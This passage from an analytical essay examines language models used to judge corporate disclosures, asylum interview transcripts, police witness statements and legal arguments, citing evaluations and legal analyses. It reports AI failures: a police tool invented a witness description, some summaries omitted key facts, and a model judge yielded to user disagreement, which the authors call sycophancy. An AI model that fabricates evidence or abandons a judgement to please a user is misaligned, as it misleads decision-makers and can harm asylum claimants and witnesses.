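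Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeepGreen*, used environmental penalties as an external check. They analysed 9,369 annual reports that Chinese companies had published between 2021 and 2023. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked out environmental terms and then, with help from a search tool, judged whether each described something the company had carried out or was only talk. In samples that students had labelled, the model scored an F1 of about 0.90 on the second task. The researchers then calculated

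implementation share = terms backed by action ÷ all environmental terms

They flagged a company if its implementation share was above average but an outside agency's rating of its environmental performance was below average.

Flagging companies with a high implementation share makes sense because the measure comes mainly from what companies say they have done. A company could score well by describing one solar roof in detail and never mentioning its dirtiest factory. Xu and colleagues added the rating because, as they acknowledge, the text measure misses selective disclosure.

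Flagged companies were about six or seven percentage points more likely to receive an environmental penalty in the same year. The simplest version of the analysis implies penalty rates of 57% for flagged companies and 50% for the rest. The flag alone explained almost none of the variation in penalties (a pseudo-R² of 0.002, where 1 is a perfect fit).

It's also unclear how much the language model contributed. A company needed a poor environmental rating to be flagged, and poorly rated companies may attract more penalties whatever their reports say. And a penalty doesn't prove that a report misled anyone, since a company can report honestly and still break an environmental rule.

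### Checking claims against company records

*EmeraldMind* (Kaoukis, Koufopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves evidence for each claim and abstains when the evidence is inconclusive. It draws on 37 reports about companies' environmental and social performance. One version retrieves passages from the reports, and another retrieves linked facts about a company, such as its emissions in a given year. A third version combines them by choosing whichever of the two verdicts is better justified.

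The researchers tested all three with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on 620 claims. The counts below are for the prompt that included examples and are calculated from the published percentages.

| Evidence given to the model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 7 | 499 |
| Passages from reports | 368 | 64 | 188 |
| Linked facts from reports | 331 | 45 | 244 |
| Combined version | 388 | 75 | 157 |

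Without evidence, the model abstained on four out of five claims and was usually right about the others. The combined version gave 274 more right answers and 68 more wrong ones. It is probably better for someone choosing which claims to investigate, but not for someone publishing accusations. The totals don't show how many mistakes were false accusations and how many were missed cases of greenwashing.

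A language model wrote the 620 claims from news articles and also labelled them, so the test may be easier than real work. The researchers also used 51 claims from a small collection based on news reports and regulators' records. The combined version answered 39 of these, 36 of them correctly. Without evidence, the model answered only 16, all correctly.

The retrieved records also came from the companies themselves. They can reveal that an advert contradicts a company's own emissions figures, but not that the company has left a polluting site out of both. Kaoukis and colleagues suggest adding regulatory data, which would help find such omissions. An abstention can also be useful, because it shows an investigator that the available records don't settle the claim.

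### Companies that write for machines

Companies also react to how people read their reports, and they know that many investors now use software to read them. Automated downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly filings rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to a summary of the working paper *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (2020).

In a blog post on the same research, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a test of whether companies had adapted. In 2011, two finance researchers published lists of words that software could use to judge the tone of financial documents. Companies that expected many automated downloads then began to avoid words on the negative list. They did not similarly cut back on words that an older, general dictionary classed as negative. The timing suggests that these companies were adjusting their language for software, not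 just for human readers.

Their filings also became easier for software to process, and managers spoke in more positive and excited tones on conference calls. In the published version, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report that companies changed their wording more when they stood to gain more from it, such as when seeking outside finance, or when they faced less risk of a lawsuit.

Better presentation isn't necessarily deceptive, and a filing that software can read easily may help everyone. Regulators still have a problem, because a change in tone can make a company look healthier when its finances haven't changed. A detector that works on old filings may also become less accurate once companies know that regulators use it.

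The same thing could happen with language models. In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini score companies' climate disclosures before and after a model rewrote them to sound greener. Average scores rose only modestly, but enough to make weak companies look more like strong ones. GPT-4o mini is far behind the best models of December 2026, and some rewrites contained invented facts, so a better judge might not have been fooled in the same way. Chuang and colleagues warn of an arms race between companies and the people who assess them.

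Companies might also improve their disclosures as they adapt to AI analysis. According to the Center On Executive Compensation's *AI Writes the Disclosure, Reads the Disclosure, then Votes on the Disclosure*, Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University argues that AI puts pressure on companies by flagging vague or evasive language. Companies might respond by giving clearer answers, or they might only learn to sound clearer.

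Checks against records are harder to defeat than checks on tone. A company can describe a year of heavy losses in positive terms, but it can't change the bank's record of its balance. Where the company controls the records, a regulator can limit its choice of what to disclose by requiring every company to report the same items.

### What an auditor or regulator can do with a flag

A flag is most useful when it leads to a small, specific check. In the insurance example, an auditor could take any of three steps:

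- Request a document, in this case the full insurance policy.
- Ask a narrower question, such as "Which of your ten largest overdue invoices does the policy cover?"
- Sample the account by selecting 30 overdue invoices and checking whether the customers paid after the year ended.

None of these steps involves accusing anyone of deception, and an honest company should usually be able to comply with them. If the finance chief responds to the narrower question by changing the subject, a model like those tested on EvasionBench could flag that too.

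A regulator could use the same approach to greenwashing. If a company says it has cut emissions by 30%, the regulator could ask which sites the figure covers and which year it starts from, then compare the answer with permits and emissions data. Calamai and colleagues note that people looking for leads can tolerate more false alarms than people trying to measure how common greenwashing is. But each check takes time, and when real cases are rare, most flags will be wrong.

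Regulators should also test how much flags help them choose which companies to inspect. If DeepGreen's rates held, a regulator who inspected 1,000 flagged companies would find only about 70 more with a penalty than one who inspected 1,000 unflagged companies. Inspecting some unflagged companies at random, as well as flagged ones, would show whether a system does better than that. Companies also couldn't rule out inspection just by writing reports that the software doesn't flag.

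An organisation also needs a rule for dropping a flag. Wang proposes that a model should revise its judgement only when given new evidence, and that firms should log every challenge and override. Nobody has yet shown that such an instruction works, but the log would still be useful. If a partner called an estimate too high and the model lowered it, a later reviewer could see who objected and whether they gave a reason.

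## Using models on testimony by individuals

Unlike an auditor, who can check a company's figures with its bank, an official deciding an asylum claim often has little evidence besides the claimant's own account, because a government that tortured someone is unlikely to confirm it. The official can compare the account with reports on the country, but these seldom show what happened to a particular person.

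The account is also harder to interpret. People who have lived through violence may remember it out of order, or leave out parts they can't bear to describe. Many speak through an interpreter, so the transcript records the interpreter's choice of words. Any of these can cause a gap or contradiction, and the text alone may not show which one did. *Asylum Interviews in the UK* (2026), an audit by the UN's refugee agency, UNHCR, found room for improvement in how UK officials assess credibility and use interpreters. A model that reads the transcripts can't fix problems that began in the interview.

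Mistakes about individuals also do more harm than mistakes about companies. An asylum claimant whom an official wrongly disbelieves may have to return to the danger they fled, whereas a wrongly flagged company may have to produce an extra document.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation to condense interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. A caseworker, not the tool, judges whether the claimant is telling the truth and recommends a decision. The tool runs on GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a critical investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, published in October 2026. GPT-4o is far behind the best models of December 2026.

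The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in two of the department's decision-making units. The pilot had two eight-week phases. In the first, 60 caseworkers received summaries and 15 did not. In the second, 45 received them and 15 did not. The caseworkers logged their own work on 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Those with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

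Reviewers also sampled decisions from both groups and found similar quality, though the evaluation doesn't report how many they sampled. However, technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the caseworkers never saw the summaries most likely to mislead them. The evaluation also describes the pilot as too small to test fully for different effects on different groups. Critics often quote its finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but that figure seems to come from a survey with 26 responses, which would mean six people.

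The tool went into general use on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by Alex Norris (2026), the minister then responsible. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* gave January 2026, which was the planned date.

The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. At the first review, 22% failed. A second review covered 56 summaries, of which 30 failed, or 15% of the original sample. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, although the reviewers may have applied a different standard.

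The later standard was lenient about omissions. According to the department's reply to an information request, quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), specialists score each summary on five criteria. One criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary fails only if it is useless for getting to know the case or scores badly on factual consistency. An accurate, readable summary could therefore pass even if it omitted the fact on which the asylum claim depends, unless the specialist decided that the omission made it useless.

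The Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries. The Home Office hasn't published the total, so the estimate assumes one summary for each of about 70,000 cases. A random sample of 203 summaries is large enough to show that the error rate is a problem, but it doesn't help claimants whose summaries nobody checked. In the pilot, the specialists checked every summary.

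### How a summary can affect credibility

Suppose a claimant says, "They held me for about three days. It could have been longer, because they never turned the light off." A model summarizes this as "The claimant was detained for three days." A medical letter in the file mentions five days. Because the summary leaves out the hedge in the transcript, a caseworker who relies on it sees a contradiction, and an honest claimant who had no way of counting the days looks unreliable.

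Omitting a fact can do similar harm. If the claimant described a brother's arrest in the interview and the summary leaves it out, the arrest may look invented when it appears in a later statement. Readers are normally right to ask why a witness didn't mention something earlier, but here they will draw the wrong conclusion because the claimant did mention it.

Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, and argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. This doesn't quite follow, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read 50 pages more quickly, and some users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But the pilot didn't measure how much of each transcript people read, so some of the saving may have come from skimming.

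None of the 11 caseworkers the Home Office interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions. They may have been right, but people often don't notice what has shaped their first impression. The summaries also didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, which made that impression harder to check. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

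### The legal objections and the government's reply

Three barristers set out the legal case against the tool in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, an opinion that the group commissioned and published in March 2026. Their objections fall under several areas of law:

- Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The barristers argue that an assessment is unlikely to be rigorous enough to satisfy it if the tool might hide or distort important facts and the department has no adequate safeguards.
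- Under public law, a department must make reasonable enquiries before it acts. Here, the barristers say, that includes measuring how accurate the summaries are and how they affect decisions. They also see a risk of irrational decisions if caseworkers rely on summaries instead of examining the source material.
- Data protection law may give claimants a right to correct inaccurate information about themselves, which they can't use if they never see the summary.
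- Equality law requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups, and the department had done little testing for bias.

According to EIN, the opinion concludes that aspects of the practice are likely to be unlawful, particularly where the department doesn't tell applicants that it uses such tools. The opinion is advice written for a campaigning client and is not binding, but its concern about disclosure is well founded. Illingworth quotes an August 2026 letter in which a minister confirms that claimants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI.

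The government's main reply is that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Norris added that the department's regular quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered every document. This partly answers the barristers, who had found no clear guidance requiring caseworkers to do so. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, respond that caseworkers don't have to verify the summary against the transcript, and that having a person make the final decision doesn't change what that person read first.

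Both sides could be right. A caseworker could read every page, as the rules require, and still interpret an ambiguous passage the way the summary suggested. Checking only whether the caseworker considered the transcript would not detect this.

The dispute may lead to an outside inspection. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a report that the UK's borders inspector asked the Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics for next year. The Home Office told WIRED that it monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations.

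The promised efficiency is hard to see in the national figures. The Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. These figures show that saving minutes on one step doesn't necessarily lead to faster decisions, but they don't establish that the tool slowed anyone down, because staffing, policy and the mix of cases all affect them.

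### Witness statements and police files

Police forces want similar tools for witnesses. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 tasks that language models could perform for police in England and Wales, such as transcribing an interview or turning it into a chronological witness statement. It also lists 17 kinds of risk and 42 examples of how these could affect a case. The study doesn't measure how often the problems occur, but some of its examples are real.

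A tool that Hertfordshire police were testing drafted a witness statement that included the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair". Nobody in the interview had described her. If the witness had signed the statement without noticing, the invented description could have strengthened a mistaken case or given the defence a reason to attack an honest witness.

Correcting the draft doesn't fully solve the problem. Calder and colleagues explain that prosecutors should list earlier drafts among the material they don't plan to use. A defence lawyer who found the invented sentence could suggest that the witness had changed their story.

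A model that tidies the language of a statement can also remove evidence. Its safeguards might delete an obscenity, although the exact words may help to prove a threat or an assault. Statements by police officers at the same scene often sound alike already, and a model could make them nearly identical, which might look like collusion. A victim's distress may also disappear when a model rewrites the account in a neutral style, so an investigator who later used the statement to judge credibility would partly be judging the model's wording.

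Some of the proposed tasks could help detect omissions. For each offence, prosecutors have to prove certain points, and a model could list any that a witness statement doesn't address. This resembles the list-and-check method that worked best on clinical notes, with the advantage that the law supplies the list. The police could then ask the witness about a missing point while there is still time. The gap is not evidence about the witness's honesty, since witnesses rarely know what the prosecution has to prove.

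### Models that hear both sides

Courts face an additional difficulty because a judge has to reach a decision even when the evidence is poor. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) points out that a model can't determine whether a person was in a certain place by consulting more law. Courts handle such uncertainty with rules on the burden of proof, which determine who loses if the evidence is insufficient. These rules let a judge reject a claim without finding that anybody lied. A model that treated every unproved claim as false would miss this distinction.

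A judge must also hear both sides and be willing to change their mind. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how far arguments sway models that act as judges, using 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. The real judges had disagreed in each case, so neither answer was clearly wrong.

Four models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates for the two sides. Twenty judge set-ups, some using the same model with different reasoning settings, then read the facts and one argument from each side. Each advocate model argued for both sides equally often on average, so each should have won about half its cases if the quality of the advocacy made no difference. Across all the pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge.

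The table shows five of the judges. The first results column covers the most uneven pairing of advocates. The second shows how often the verdict changed when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. For the last two columns, a judge first decided the case without any arguments, then read one argument for the opposite result, either in a fresh prompt or in a conversation that included its earlier answer.

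| Judge | Cases won by the stronger advocate | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Changed its answer, fresh prompt | Changed its answer, earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro after the first column) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

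A low persuadability score can mean either that a model judges independently or that it can't follow the argument. GPT-5 nano seems the hardest to sway in the first column, but it changed most of its verdicts when the order changed, and it was usually persuaded when it read only one side. It probably couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones, so a better advocate gained little.

Gemini's results look more like independent judgement. It rarely changed its answer after reading one side, yet the better advocate still had an advantage when Gemini read both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its answer in a fresh prompt but changed it in more than half of the trials when it could see that it had already answered and that a user now disagreed. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. An investigator who challenges a model's first reading of a statement might therefore change the model's answer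 without giving it a good reason. All of these models are weaker than the best models of December 2026.

Being open to argument is good only if the argument deserves to succeed, which is hard to measure when experts disagree about the right answer. Suttle and Lillis looked for signs that legal content mattered. When the same model argued both sides, the side that also had a summary of the real case's arguments won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. Form may matter too, since all four set-ups of the Qwen models favoured whichever advocate made more separate arguments.

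Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, barely better than chance, so their opinions didn't settle what a good argument was. Both graduates, like the judge models, rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it the worst.

The experiment concerned disputes about law, with the facts already summarised, so it doesn't show how easily a lawyer could get a model to judge a witness credible. A direct test would use transcripts of testimony about events that researchers had filmed. One advocate would point to a relevant passage that the model had overlooked, and another would restate earlier points more eloquently. A good model should change its judgment more often in response to the first advocate. The difference would matter to a claimant without a lawyer,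 who may have a strong case but present it badly.

### When a model accuses and a person decides

Governments usually offer human review as the safeguard against a model's mistakes. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (December 2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues tested how people respond when a model judges whether somebody is lying. The analysis covered 373 people, who each read ten accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident, half of them honest. The deceptive ones were mostly true accounts with lies embedded in them, which makes them closer to half-truths than the pure fabrications used in many experiments are.

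Participants saw each account beside a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector, on a scale from "deceptive" to "truthful". A verdict near either end meant high confidence. The researchers had invented the detector, which let them control its accuracy. It was right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% of the time for others. Participants then gave their own judgement on the same scale.

On a 100-point scale, people moved the detector's "deceptive" verdicts an average of 19 points towards "truthful", but moved its "truthful" verdicts only 5 points the other way. Even with the detector that was right 89% of the time, they moved "deceptive" verdicts by 17 points. They also moved further from "deceptive" verdicts that the detector gave with more confidence.

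Loconte and colleagues interpret this last result as an aversion to confident accusations. Part of the result may be arithmetic, because someone who answers near the middle of the scale will be further from a confident verdict than from a hesitant one, whatever they think of the detector. The gap between accusations and "truthful" verdicts is harder to explain this way. It fits people's usual tendency to believe others, and people may also hesitate to call a stranger a liar.

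The researchers used AUC to measure how well people separated honest accounts from deceptive ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen honest account gets a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen deceptive one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector's accuracy | Detector alone (AUC) | People who saw its verdicts (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 89% | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Human review therefore made the good detector's verdicts less accurate and didn't significantly improve the bad one's. The experiment had no group without a detector, but people working alone usually do little better than chance, so seeing the good detector's verdicts probably made people more accurate. They would have been more accurate still if they had accepted those verdicts. People who thought they were better at detecting lies than the AI tended to depart further from its verdicts.

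This doesn't mean officials should accept a model's accusations. No detector now available for everyday testimony is known to be right 89% of the time. Half of the accounts in the experiment were deceptive, but if only one in 20 were, about seven in ten accusations from a detector that accurate would be wrong. A reviewer reluctant to accuse would then often be right. The participants also had no money at stake and knew of no consequences for the people they judged.

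Whether a reviewer asks for the verdict may also matter. Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people who chose to consult a lie-detection algorithm were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw its output automatically. An official who already suspects a claimant may be the most likely to request a verdict and accept it.

An asylum summary is even harder for a caseworker to challenge than a verdict of "deceptive". The caseworker can see that the verdict is the model's judgement and disagree with it, but a summary that omits the claimant's explanation for a discrepancy looks like any other summary. Evidence that people resist open accusations therefore gives little reason to expect that caseworkers would catch omissions by tools like the Home Office's.

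### What European law covers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has specific rules for machine assessment of credibility. It doesn't ban AI lie detectors in policing or migration outright. It classes several relevant uses as "high-risk", to the extent that other laws allow them at all:

| Setting | Uses classed as high-risk |
|---|---|
| Policing | Polygraphs and similar tools; evaluating the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations or prosecutions |
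| Migration and asylum | Polygraphs and similar tools; helping officials examine applications, including assessing the reliability of evidence |
| Courts | Helping judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts |

A program that labels a transcript "deceptive" seems to count as a tool similar to a polygraph, even though it doesn't measure physical signs such as pulse. High-risk systems need risk management, logs, human oversight and suitable accuracy. Organisations that use them to help make decisions about people must generally tell those people, though special rules apply to law enforcement.

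The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. The developer of a tool that summarises interviews might claim this exemption, since the tool doesn't assess anyone's honesty. An asylum seeker could reply that the summary shapes the evidence an official uses to judge their honesty.

These high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for this group of uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Anyone planning to rely on the duties should check the amended timetable to confirm when they apply.

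The Act doesn't bind the Home Office when it decides claims in the UK. The barristers' opinion notes that the UK government has not introduced its own AI legislation, so claimants depend on general laws on human rights, equality, data protection and fair administration. In its *AI Playbook*, the government also tells departments to understand a tool's limits and maintain meaningful human control. According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office confirmed that it had not followed the playbook's principles for the asylum tools.

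### Benefits that people can check

The case for using models starts with the weaknesses of the present system, in which caseworkers get tired, differ from one another and have long files to read. A model can apply the same list of questions to every transcript and compare page 4 with page 47. It might detect two conflicting dates, or a remark in the middle of an interview that supports a claim made at the end. People also leave things out when they summarise, and Calder and colleagues suggest that using an automated tool may make them more alert to omissions.

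These benefits depend on how well the tool performs. Reading every page is of little use if the summary omits the important fact, as some of the Home Office's summaries may have done. Asking the same questions doesn't guarantee the same answers, since even the stronger judges in Suttle and Lillis's experiment changed at least one verdict in ten when the order changed. An organisation could reduce this risk by running each case in both orders and sending it to a person when the answers differ.

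Finding contradictions is the most promising use, but a model told to look only for contradictions will produce a list of reasons to disbelieve the claimant. It should also look for passages that support the account and for any explanation the claimant gave. For the claimant who was unsure how long the detention lasted, a useful report would quote the remark about the light beside the date in the medical letter, with a page reference for each. The caseworker could then read both passages without relying on the model's summary.

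The claimant should see the report too. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summarising interviews with people whose first language isn't English adds to the risk of misinterpretation. The claimant may be the only person who can say that an interpreter chose the wrong word, or that the summary leaves out the most important event. Giving them a chance to respond would use some of the time the tool was meant to save.

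The Home Office could use cases it has already decided to test its main safeguard, the requirement that caseworkers read all the evidence. One group of experienced caseworkers would get the full transcript and a summary from which researchers had removed one important fact. A second group would get the same transcript with a complete summary. If both groups mentioned the fact equally often in their decisions, that would support the claim that reading all the evidence protects claimants. If the first group mentioned it less often, the requirement would not be enough.
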